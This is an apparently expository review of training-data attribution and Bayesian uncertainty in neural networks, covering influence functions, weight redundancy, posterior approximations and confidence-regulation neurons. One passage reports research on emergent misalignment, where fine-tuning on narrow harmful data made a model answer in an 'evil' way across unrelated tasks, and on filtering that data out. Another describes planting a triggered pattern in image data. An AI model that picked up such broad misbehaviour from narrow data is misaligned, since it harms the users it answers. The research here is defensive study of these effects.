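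BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method for wh-islands and did worse on everything else. Its perfect score follows almost automatically from the design. Sindlinger and colleagues had identified reflexives by their word forms, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one keyword score from the other leaves a search for that one word. For facts, the same subtraction works against BM25. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so Paris drops out of the search. BM25 did considerably better when it ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

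Many of the apparent misses were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but can still train a model to match a pronoun to "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the single-entity sentences had also been removed, because the filter deleted such sentences when the entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. The strict definition of a hit therefore understates how often the method found removed data.

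Other misses came from the method. About 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues trace these fragments to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

The exact percentages also depend on the filter and the scoring. In a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences, only 62% of the sentences the filter selected for wh-islands had the property, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. Adjusting the models' probabilities for sentence length raised K-FAC's result for reflexives from 30% to 46% and lowered its result for polarity items from 51% to 28%, though the polarity test used only eight questions. K-FAC remained the best of the three methods on grammar in both cases.

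This experiment supports attributing behaviour to kinds of training data. The models learned to use reflexives from sentences with reflexives, and influence functions rank such sentences highly more often than would happen by chance. The experiment does not show that any particular top-ranked sentence mattered, because nobody retrained a model with only that sentence removed.

### Changing the measured behaviour

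Subtracting a training sentence's influence on the wrong answer changes the behaviour being explained, from how probable the correct answer is to how much more probable it is than the wrong one. Ranking sentences by their influence on the correct answer alone gave similar results for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts. The results were much worse for reflexives and polarity items, since most of what makes "The boy hurt himself" probable has nothing to do with reflexives. Outside such tests, users rarely have a matching wrong answer to compare against.

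Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, offer another way to focus on the behaviour of interest. They replace the loss on a test example with the activity of a concept inside the model. If v is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the concept, and a(x) is the activity on a test input x, the score of a training example z becomes

I(z) = ∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

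where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The direction v can come from a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, or from a sparse autoencoder. If it comes from an autoencoder, the attribution also depends on which features that autoencoder happened to learn.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removing the examples with the highest attribution scores and retraining lowered this rating substantially on every dataset, and Concept Influence worked best on all four. They report that it filtered out the harmful data better than ordinary influence functions did with the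 same amount of computation, and that approximations requiring less computation did about as well as influence functions in many settings.

The fastest variant multiplies v by the model's activity on each training example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. However, it measures whether a text expresses the concept, not whether training on it would change the model. A text that the model would have written anyway can score highly, even though training on it would change almost nothing. This may be good enough for filtering, but it is weaker evidence of where a behaviour came from. Half of each dataset was harmful, so the retraining test again concerns groups of examples.

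### Do the methods agree?

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods ranked the training data the same way. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity measured by a separate model, or shared words.

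Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same type but little between methods of different types. The rank correlation between gradients and text similarity was negligible. The pattern was similar across models, so it is probably not specific to one setup.

In another test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type, and guessing would give 50%. Some pairs of methods did well despite a negligible rank correlation, including plain gradient similarity and a version that uses the Hessian. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the whole ranking.

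A simpler explanation is that their predictor could learn, separately for each test example, that one ranking is the reverse of the other. Kendall's τ, one of their measures of rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The predictor's accuracy should therefore be about (1 + |τ|)/2, so 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average τ near zero suggests that two methods agree on some test examples and reverse each other on others. In that case, it would not be safe to replace one method with the other without first checking whether their rankings agree or are reversed.

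Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check which rankings were right, and methods that agree could share the same error. The disagreement still matters if such scores are used to pay authors or assign blame, because the result may depend on the type of method.

### Models too large to retrain

The largest models retrained in these experiments had about 8 billion weights, and retraining them meant repeating only the fine-tuning. Developers of leading models could do the same for their own fine-tuning data. For pretraining data, even with the corrections of Vary and colleagues, an LDS based on 32 subsets and two seeds requires 64 training runs on half the data, which takes about as much compute as pretraining the model 32 times. MAGIC would take as much compute as three to five pretraining runs for each output, and checking its prediction by retraining would take more.

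Researchers can calculate scores for larger models without checking them by retraining. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues did this for models with 7 and 35 billion weights, and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. Without retraining, researchers cannot tell whether the method missed the important documents or the models learned the facts from other ones.

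Results from small models may not carry over to large ones either. For reflexives, K-FAC found the removed property more often in models trained on less text. With larger training sets, it returned more sentences with related constructions. Nobody knows how much two pretraining runs of a leading model would differ on a typical question, so the results of even a single repeated run would be hard to interpret.

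For pretraining, the design of Sindlinger and colleagues takes the least compute, with one additional run for each kind of data removed. It could show whether a leading model learned a skill from medical textbooks, though not from which textbook, provided the effect is larger than the training noise and nothing else in the data teaches the same skill.

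## What redundant weights do to Bayesian uncertainty

Retraining a model on the same data gives a spread of different models. Bayesian methods use a similar spread, the posterior over the weights, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Redundant weights widen the posterior, but not all of the extra width reaches the predictions. Recall that the variance of an outcome y at input x has two parts:

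Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, w)] + Var(f_w(x))

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. The epistemic term depends on the weights w only through the prediction f_w(x), so swapping or splitting neurons adds nothing to it. The variance of the weights is a separate quantity and may stay above zero even with unlimited data.

### Why the posterior need not shrink to a point

In ordinary statistical models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that the posterior concentrates around the true parameters, with a width proportional to 1/√n after n observations. The theorem requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. Redundant weights make this matrix singular, which means the data do not distinguish parameter values at all in some directions.

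The earlier model s = a + b shows the result. Let the noise variance be 1, and give a and b independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The Fisher matrix is singular, just as the model's Hessian was. The data determine the sum a + b ever more precisely, but tell us nothing about the difference a − b, whose variance stays at its prior value of 2. Since a is half the sum plus half the difference, its variance is

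Var(a) = (Var(a + b) + Var(a − b)) / 4

This is 0.52 after ten observations and 0.50 after a million.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, measures volumes instead of counting weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is called the learning coefficient and m is a whole number. An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. For s = a + b, the near-optimal settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ and not 1. Watanabe showed that the Bayesian prediction's expected excess error is about λ/n. The spare weight therefore costs nothing in accuracy, although the posterior never settles on a value for it.

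The posterior also need not spread evenly over the equivalent weights. If the model is s = a·b and the true value of s is 0, the optimal settings form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0. The near-optimal region is widest where the lines cross, which gives m = 2, and the posterior slowly concentrates there as the amount of data grows.

### Just enough neurons

Rügamer works out the limiting posterior for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a Gaussian prior. If the network has exactly as many neurons as the true function needs, the identifiability theorems show that only swapping or rescaling neurons leaves the function unchanged. The lowest-penalty weights have a fixed scale, so Rügamer concludes that with unlimited data the posterior becomes an equal mixture of M! points, one for each ordering of the M neurons.

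Suppose two neurons have output weights 1 and −1. In half of the posterior, the first position holds the neuron with weight 1, and in the other half it holds the one with −1. The output weight in that position has mean 0 and variance 1, even though every sampled network computes the same function. This variance measures how different the two neurons' output weights are. A network built from the mean weights would have two output weights of 0, so its output would not depend on its input.

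The posterior converges to isolated points only if the scale of the weights is fixed, and a fixed prior does not fully fix it. For example, suppose a neuron has input weight u and output weight v, and the function determines only their product, uv = 1. Under a standard normal prior, the density at u = 2, v = ½ is about a third of that at u = v = 1. More data do not change this ratio, so an exact posterior would stay spread over different scales. In practice, training with a penalty on the weights does not fix the scale either. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, calculated the lowest penalty that small trained image classifiers could reach by rescaling alone, and none of the networks had reached it.

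### Surplus neurons

One extra neuron turns isolated points into a continuous curve, because two copies can now split a needed neuron's contribution in any proportion. Rügamer's description of this case builds on *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026). At the lowest penalty, copy m has the original neuron's weights multiplied by √c_m, where c_m is its share. All such splits have the same penalty, so neither the likelihood nor the prior density favours one over another.

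The splits differ in how much room surrounds them. A neuron with p inputs has p + 1 weights, which we can treat as a vector of length r. If its direction may deviate from the original by a small fixed angle, the available volume grows as r^p. Multiplying these volumes over the copies and substituting c = r² gives

density of the shares ∝ Π c_m^(α−1), with α = (p + 1)/2

This is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that sum to 1. We get the same distribution if we draw each copy's weight vector from the Gaussian prior and divide the vector's squared length by the total for all copies.

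For k copies, each share has mean 1/k and variance

Var(c) = (k − 1) / (k²(kα + 1))

With five inputs, α = 3. For two copies, each share has mean ½ and variance 1/(4 × 7) = 0.036, so its standard deviation is about 0.19. If the original neuron contributes 6 to a prediction, each copy contributes 3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The posterior probability that the split is at least as uneven as 1 and 5 is 7%. The two contributions always add to 6, so as the data grow, the variance of the prediction goes to zero while the variance of each share stays at 0.036.

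The value of α depends on the shape of the neighbourhood around the splits. Both papers define it as a tube of constant width, but such a tube would give every r the same weight. That would make α = ½ and the standard deviation for two copies 0.35, so the derivation seems to require the fixed angle instead. The law also covers only weights near the lowest penalty. Under a fixed prior, a split such as 10 and −4 is less probable but not impossible. None of this affects the main conclusion that the shares stay uncertain however much data we have.

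### What the samplers found

Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, then sampled the posteriors of networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons, using between 64 and 16,384 observations. The main sampler was NUTS, which uses gradients to propose distant moves. Each chain, or sequence of samples, started from weights that an optimiser had found.

With five neurons, the predictions converged to the true function as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights across orderings stayed constant. Within a single ordering, the variance vanished. A fixed prior should leave some variance, so the chains may not have had time to explore the rescalings. In the wider networks, Rügamer matched each sampled neuron to the true neuron it most resembled and calculated the shares. For groups of 2 to 14 copies, the shares closely followed the Dirichlet distribution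 with α = 3.

The chains moved freely among the splits but almost never between orderings. A chain that stays on the lowest-penalty set can reassign a copy from one true neuron to another only by passing through a point where the copy's share is exactly zero. Rügamer proves that an idealised sampler that moves continuously has probability zero of passing through such a point. NUTS does not satisfy the proof's assumptions, but its chains still averaged fewer than one change of ordering in every setting.

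The usual check on whether sampling has run for long enough compares the variance between chains with the variance within each chain. Redundant weights complicate this check because two chains with different orderings of the neurons appear to disagree however long they run. In a 40-neuron network, uncertainty measured on the weights barely changed as data were added, while uncertainty measured on the predictions fell below a preset threshold. Someone monitoring only the weights would have kept sampling or collecting data unnecessarily.

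Redundant weights can also harm continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to the first task and penalises changes to the important ones. It scores weights one at a time, so it does not account for the way copies of a neuron can compensate for one another. In a 20-neuron network trained on a function that needed five, this inflated the estimated importance of groups of copies about sevenfold. The second task used the same hidden features in a new combination, and the excessive penalties made it harder to learn. Correcting the scores lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125 and helped at all five penalty strengths tested.

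### Weights that look like the prior

In larger networks, single weights can appear to have learned nothing. Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with the linear network

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_Mv_M) · x

whose data determine only the total slope β. By symmetry, each product u_mv_m must average β/M. If the prior variance of each weight is τ², the posterior variance is also τ², apart from a term that shrinks as 1/M². With β = 1 and M = 100, each weight has almost exactly its prior distribution, and the covariance between u_m and v_m is only 0.01. Yet the hundred products together always sum to 1.

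This differs from Rügamer's limit, in which each copy's weights shrink as the network widens. The weights in the linear example need not stay near the lowest penalty, and far more settings have large products that partly cancel. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of ReLU networks near the lowest penalty does not determine the shape of the full posterior.

They checked the pattern with up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains. In networks with four hidden layers, the distributions of weights in the middle layers stayed close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were very narrow. The weights were also correlated in intricate ways, so the data had still shaped the posterior. A measure computed one weight at a time would miss what the network had learned, because it leaves out these correlations.

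Even comparisons between whole layers can be uninformative. For ReLU networks without biases, Kobialka and colleagues prove that two adjacent layers with d₁ and d₂ weights and the same prior variance satisfy

E‖W₁‖² − E‖W₂‖² = τ²(d₁ − d₂)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of a layer's squared weights. The proof uses the rescaling symmetry, which makes the loss respond equally to enlarging either layer. With τ² = 1, a layer of 100 weights exceeds a neighbouring layer of 20 weights by 80, whatever the data. The difference in average size therefore says nothing about which layer matters more for the task.

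### Approximations that treat weights as independent

Sampling from the posterior takes a lot of computation, so practitioners often fit a simpler distribution to it. Variational inference usually gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model in which this approximation goes wrong and every quantity can be calculated exactly.

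The model predicts the average of K weights. The prior variance of each weight is K, so the prior variance of the prediction is 1 for every K, and we can set the noise variance to 1 as well. After N observations, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 1/(1 + N). The best approximation with independent weights gives 1/(1 + N/K), as if the data had been divided by the number of weights. For ten observations, the variances are:

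| Weights | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In the exact posterior, if one weight is too high, the others are lower to compensate. The approximation cannot represent this because it treats the weights as independent. It gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were known, but when the weights vary independently, their errors no longer cancel. With many weights, the uncertainty in the prediction is almost as large as it was under the prior, even though adding weights has not changed the prediction problem.

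Kurle and colleagues also construct an approximation that averages over all the weight changes that leave the function the same. It fits the training data as well as the independent version built from the same settings, but the standard objective penalises the independent version more. This extra penalty disappears only if the independent version equals the prior, so fitting pulls the weights towards the prior. When the paper was published, nobody had an efficient way to calculate the extra penalty for a real network.

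Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that independent weights suffice for deep networks, because they can represent almost any distribution of predictions when the network has at least two hidden layers. Kurle and colleagues reply that the fitting procedure may not find a good approximation even if one exists.

### A flat Gaussian on a curved valley

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, and its width in each direction depends on the curvature of the loss. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) attributes the approximation's poor performance in neural networks to redundant weights.

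For the earlier ReLU neuron, whose input and output weights have the product uv = 1, the equivalent settings lie on a curve, but a Gaussian approximation extends along a straight line. At u = v = 1, the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. With a prior variance of 1, a step of one standard deviation in this direction leads to u = 1.71 and v = 0.29. The product falls to 0.5, which halves the neuron's contribution, even though the approximation treats the direction as flat.

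The size of the error also depends on the scale of the trained weights. If they are u = 4 and v = ¼, the function is the same as before, but a step of the same length along the new flat direction lowers the product only to 0.94. The Laplace approximation therefore gives the same function different uncertainties at the two settings of the weights.

A common remedy is to replace the network by its linear approximation at the trained weights. In the example, the product uv becomes u + v − 1, which stays exactly 1 along the flat direction. This explains why an additional approximation can improve the result. Roy and colleagues propose a different remedy, which takes many small steps and recalculates the directions at each one, moving only where the predictions on the training data change. These were the accuracies of the three versions:

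| Test images | Sampled Laplace | Linearised | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

On the digits and the clothing, the first version's accuracy is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The first version did better on the photographs because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior there, which also shrinks the predicted uncertainty almost to zero.

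The small-step method has a cost besides computing time. It treats two weight settings as equivalent if they give the same outputs on the training data, which is a weaker condition than computing the same function. The earlier functions f and g fit the same three points, and so does every function

2·relu(x) − b·relu(x − c), with b = 2/(3 − c)

for c between 1 and 2. The path from f to g therefore lies entirely within the directions that the method leaves out, yet the prediction at x = 5 changes from 6 to 4 along it. This disagreement is real epistemic uncertainty. The method still detected unfamiliar images better than the other two did, so the directions it keeps must also carry useful information about inputs outside the training data.

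### How many modes matter

A chain that stays in one region of the posterior misses something only if other regions contain different functions, rather than reorderings of the same ones. In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) report that most of the posterior's modes (its peaks) are functionally equivalent, but that even very simple networks have some that represent different functions. Sampling all the modes made their example network generalise much better.

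Laurent and colleagues found similar evidence in larger image classifiers. They compared approximations built around one trained network with versions that combined ten independently trained networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, combining ten Laplace approximations raised accuracy from 70.7% to 75.2%. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 41% to 20%. However, the predicted probabilities of single-network approximations often matched their accuracy better.

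Deep ensembles are a simpler method that trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions, without sampling around any of them. In the same comparison, an ensemble had 75.9% accuracy and accepted only 16% of unfamiliar images. Laurent and colleagues also measured how closely each method matched the posterior, and the ensembles scored perfectly. This was almost guaranteed, because the target was itself a collection of 1,000 independently trained networks. Better evidence for ensembles is that pairs of these networks consistently gave different predictions, so they were not just reorderings of one network.

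According to Rügamer, an ensemble has the right limiting distribution if every network has just enough neurons and the data are unlimited, since each member then reaches a random ordering of the same solution. With surplus neurons, the solution can be split among them in many ways, and each member contributes only one. The ensemble therefore describes the weights poorly, but all the splits make the same predictions.

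The ensemble is further from the posterior when data are scarce. Rügamer compared ten trained networks with ten chains of posterior samples, each started from a trained network. With 64 observations and five neurons, the prediction error was 0.281 for the ensemble and 0.220 for the chains. With 64 observations and 40 neurons, the ensemble had the lower error, at 0.258 against 0.299. With 2,048 observations and 40 neurons, both had an error of 0.204. Kobialka and colleagues found that prediction scores levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, far fewer than the number of equivalent orderings of the neurons.

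### Is unused weight variance epistemic?

Rügamer argues that epistemic uncertainty should include the variance of the weights even when it doesn't affect predictions. If epistemic uncertainty means not knowing which parameter values are right, it includes uncertainty about the split between two copies of a neuron. Measures based on predictions are zero for such splits by construction, so they don't reveal this uncertainty to anyone who uses the weights directly, for example to prune a network, interpret its neurons or protect them during continual learning. The sevenfold error in the importance scores shows that this can matter in practice.

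Roy and colleagues start from the opposite principle, that a posterior should assign one density to each function, regardless of which weights represent it. On this view, the variance between equivalent settings is an artifact of the parameterization. The most common measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between weights and prediction, also excludes this variance, because learning which of several identical networks is "right" would not change the prediction. Rügamer also accepts that working with functions avoids most of the problem.

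Another weakness of the weight variance as a measure of ignorance is that it depends on units. Recording an input in centimetres instead of metres makes the corresponding weights 100 times smaller and their variance 10,000 times smaller, without changing what anyone knows. Rügamer's extended measure adds the weight variance to the predictive variance, although the two have different units. Reporting them separately is more informative. Only the predictive variance matters to someone who acts on predictions, but for someone who wants to edit or protect a particular neuron, the weight variance is a useful warning that the data did not determine the neuron's role.

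### When noise and ignorance trade places

Weight redundancy leaves predictions alone because equivalent weights compute the same function for every input. Another kind of redundancy does not have this protection. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks that receive an additional random input z for each observation:

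y = f(x, z; w) + ε

The variable z stands for something unobserved that affects the outcome. For example, x might contain a patient's body weight and blood pressure, y the response to a treatment, and z the patient's stress level that day. Variation due to z and ε counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and variation due to w counts as epistemic uncertainty. Because z is unobserved, the fitting procedure has to infer its value for every training example together with the network's weights.

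In the simplest case, the network is one neuron that depends on w(x + z). For any positive constant C, we can replace the weight and the noise by

w′ = w/C and z′ = (C − 1)x + Cz

and the output stays the same, because x + z′ = C(x + z). Suppose w = 2, x = 3 and z = 0.5, which gives 2 × 3.5 = 7. With C = ½, the new values are w′ = 4 and z′ = −1.25, and the output is 4 × 1.75 = 7.

The two versions give different predictions for a new patient, because the z inferred for an earlier patient no longer applies and the model draws a new z from a distribution centred on zero. At x = 3 and z = 0, the original predicts 6 and the alternative predicts 12. The alternative also doubles the effect of the noise, so it overstates the aleatoric uncertainty. Neither error can be detected from how well the model fits the training data.

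More data can even make the problem worse. If x has an average square of 4 and z has variance 1, the average square of z′ is

4(1 − C)² + C²

This is 1 for the true values, where C = 1, and 0.8 for C = 0.8. A normal prior favours smaller values of z, so the alternative gains 0.1 in log-probability per observation, or about 100 for a thousand observations. The prior on w counts only once, so it cannot offset a gain that grows with the number of observations. The most probable combination of weight and noise therefore does not approach the true values, and the alternative with C = 0.8 has a slope 25% too high. Yacoby and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with one hidden layer and any bounded prior on the weights.

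Their theorem concerns the single most probable combination, so averaging over every z might avoid the bias. For realistic networks, this average is too hard to calculate, and the usual variational approximation can bring the bias back. Yacoby and colleagues fitted the model to five draws of a synthetic dataset from several starting points, including the true values. On four of the five, the solution with the best objective came from starting at the biased combination, and it fitted the training data worse than the true function did. By contrast, in an ordinary Bayesian network without z, the predictions approach the true function under mild conditions, despite the redundant weights.

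The error can affect the choice of where to collect data. A system that selects inputs with high epistemic uncertainty would pass over those where this uncertainty is wrongly counted as noise, even though measurements there could be useful.

Yacoby and colleagues' remedy enforces the assumption that z is independent of x, which ordinary fitting does not enforce. In the example, z′ contains the term (C − 1)x, so it depends on x unless C = 1. Their method starts with the inferred noise at zero and the other weights taken from an ordinary trained network, then requires the inferred noise to stay independent of x and to follow its prior distribution. They report better predictions and uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. But the remedy relies on the assumption being true. If stress rises with blood pressure, forcing the two to be independent attributes part of the effect of stress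 to blood pressure, and the mistake cannot be detected from the observed responses alone.

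## Tracing an uncertainty estimate to examples and neurons

An uncertainty estimate is a number computed from one or more models, so researchers can try to attribute it in the same way as a prediction. They remove a training example or a neuron and see whether the estimate changes. Some studies measure how widely predictions vary between retrained models. Others use the entropy of a single model's output, which measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the possible answers:

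H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if one answer has a probability of 1, and about 1.10 nats if three answers are equally likely.

### Examples that narrow the spread

Because of training noise, every prediction has a distribution over runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure how this distribution changes when an example is missing. If X is the prediction of a model trained on all the data and Y that of a model trained without the example,

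mean influence = E[X] − E[Y]

variance influence = Var(Y) − Var(X)

A positive variance influence means that predictions vary more across runs without the example, so the example was making the prediction more certain. Suppose every run on the full data predicts 6, but without one example half the runs predict 4 and half predict 8. The variance influence is 4, but the mean influence is 0, so a ranking by average effect would put this example at the bottom.

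The Wasserstein distance responds to both kinds of change. When both datasets have the same number of runs, we compute it by sorting each set of predictions, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the differences, which gives 2 here.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a synthetic regression task with one input variable. Removing the example x₃₀ shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread of predictions. They selected x₃₁ by Wasserstein distance rather than variance influence, so removing another example might have widened the spread even more.

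In an experiment on MNIST, influence functions identified training images whose removal should make a prediction vary less between training runs while barely changing its average. Retraining without those images confirmed this. The method could help developers who want repeatable results, although a prediction can be consistent across runs and still be wrong.

They also removed a random tenth of the data 20 times, trained 50 models on each remainder, and ranked the 20 removals by their effects. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by variance influence overlapped by 8% for the concrete-strength data and 11% for MNIST, compared with the 10% expected for unrelated rankings. Part of this disagreement may be noise. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% if the predictions are roughly normal, and removing a random tenth of the data may well change the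 variance by less than that.

Predicting a change in variance without retraining is also harder than predicting a change in the mean. The method shifts each trained model's prediction s by that model's own estimated change Δ, and the new variance is

Var(s + Δ) = Var(s) + 2·Cov(s, Δ) + Var(Δ)

A shift that is the same in every run leaves the variance across runs unchanged, so any change in variance depends on how the shifts differ between runs. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested several methods on the random removals, only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance. The success on MNIST therefore shows that influence functions can find some images with a large effect on the variance, but it doesn't show that they can rank arbitrary removals.

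### Scoring examples by entropy

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, calculate an uncertainty score from a single trained network. They choose a query, the input whose prediction they want to explain, and score a set S of training examples by

score(S) = H[f | D without S] − H[f | D]

where f is the output for the query, before any noise, and D is the training data. The score is the amount of information about f that we would lose without S.

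A single trained network has only one output for the query, so there is no entropy to calculate. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. In this distribution, the prior covariance between two outputs is the dot product of their gradients with respect to the weights. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance v, which gives

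score(S) = ½ ln(v without S / v with S)

The variance depends on the training inputs and the noise level but not on the targets. The earlier model fits one number to the targets 0, 1 and 2, with prior and noise variances of 1. The variance v is 1/4 with all three examples and 1/3 with any two, so each example scores ½ ln(4/3) = 0.14 nats. Dropping the 0 raises the prediction and dropping the 2 lowers it, but both reduce epistemic uncertainty equally when included. A mislabelled example would get the same score. In a real network, the targets still matter indirectly, because they affect the trained weights at which we calculate the gradients.

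Unlike influence functions, the score accounts for near-duplicates. Removing one of the two earlier examples with the target 5 loses 0.32 nats, while removing both loses 1.52 nats, more than twice the sum of the separate losses.

Finding the highest-scoring set is hard, so Tailor and colleagues also use information gain, the entropy that training on S alone would remove. They prove that the two scores agree to leading order when the noise is large. They also describe information gain as submodular, meaning that an example adds less the more examples we already have. Repeatedly choosing the example that adds the most would then achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain. But information gain about a single query is not submodular in general. Suppose we want to know a, one example measures a + b, and another measures b, where a and b are independent. Measuring b alone gives no information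 about a, but measuring it after a + b does.

The experiments tested whether the scores find important examples, with these results:

- **Changing a prediction.** Tailor and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples of the query's class and retrained. On small clothing images, this caused more errors than removing the examples chosen by any older method. On CIFAR-10 photographs TRAK came close, and on a language task an influence-function method was better when they removed few examples.
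- **Finding planted examples.** They added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and changed the labels, so that the pattern triggered a wrong answer. On average, the entropy score's top 50 included nearly all of the 50 relevant images. Influence functions found 6% of them, but simply comparing the network's internal activity found 98.5%.
- **Training on a small subset.** A network trained on the 1% of CIFAR-10 with the highest information gain was 35.3% accurate, compared with 30.8% for a random 1%. The entropy-loss score did markedly worse than information gain.

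None of these tests measured uncertainty after retraining. They support using the scores to find useful examples, but they do not establish that removing those examples makes a query's predictions more uncertain by the calculated amount. Testing that would require retraining with many seeds, with and without the examples, and comparing the spread of the predictions.

The scores also depend on how the network represents its function. For two of the image experiments, Tailor and colleagues first converted the networks to a parameterisation that preserves predictions but rescales gradients. This choice can change the ranking of the examples. For instance, a network with two relu neurons and one input weight per neuron can compute relu(x) + relu(y) with all weights equal to 1. With training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query (1, 1) and a noise variance of 1, both examples score 0.35 nats. Multiplying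 the first neuron's input weight by 4 and dividing its output weight by 4 leaves the function unchanged but changes the scores to 1.17 and 0.30.

### Neurons that shrink the logits

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) described neurons in GPT-2, which they called entropy neurons, that affect the entropy of these probabilities but hardly change the ranking of the tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons change the entropy with so little effect on the ranking.

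Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have large output weights, but their direct effect on the logits is small. The model computes the logits by multiplying its final vector by the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in this space have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons have little direct effect because they write almost entirely into these directions.

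Entropy neurons still make the vector longer. Before the multiplication, the model applies layer normalisation, which centres the vector and divides it by its standard deviation. A longer vector is divided by a larger number, so the part that affects the logits shrinks. Suppose the centred vector has length 1 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component of length √3. The length becomes √(1 + 3) = 2, so normalisation halves every logit (apart from any constant offset).

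Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Halving them to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives 51%, 31% and 19%, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident.

This can limit losses from confident mistakes. In the example, the neuron raises the loss (the correct token's negative log probability) from 0.41 to 0.68 if the most likely token is correct, but lowers it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the least likely one is. Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-2 small. When they capped the activity of neuron 11.2378 (number 2,378 in layer 11) at its average, the loss fell slightly on correct predictions and rose on some confidently wrong ones.

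The mechanism was tested by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activity and measuring the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation divisor held constant. If a neuron works only by changing the divisor, the effect should disappear in the second measurement. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the effect depended on normalisation. In Pythia and Gemma the share was only 30% to 40%, so the explanation is incomplete for those models.

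The neurons are most active when text repeats itself. A model can then predict the next token by copying, and is usually very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Capping neuron 11.2378 at its average from the first half reduced entropy in the second half by up to 70%. For repeated phrases in ordinary text, the largest reduction was about 20%.

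### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

When a model has little information about the next token, a sensible default is to predict tokens according to how common they are. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons, which they call token frequency neurons, that move the model's predictions closer to or further from this default. Each neuron raises or lowers every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The researchers mainly studied Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens.

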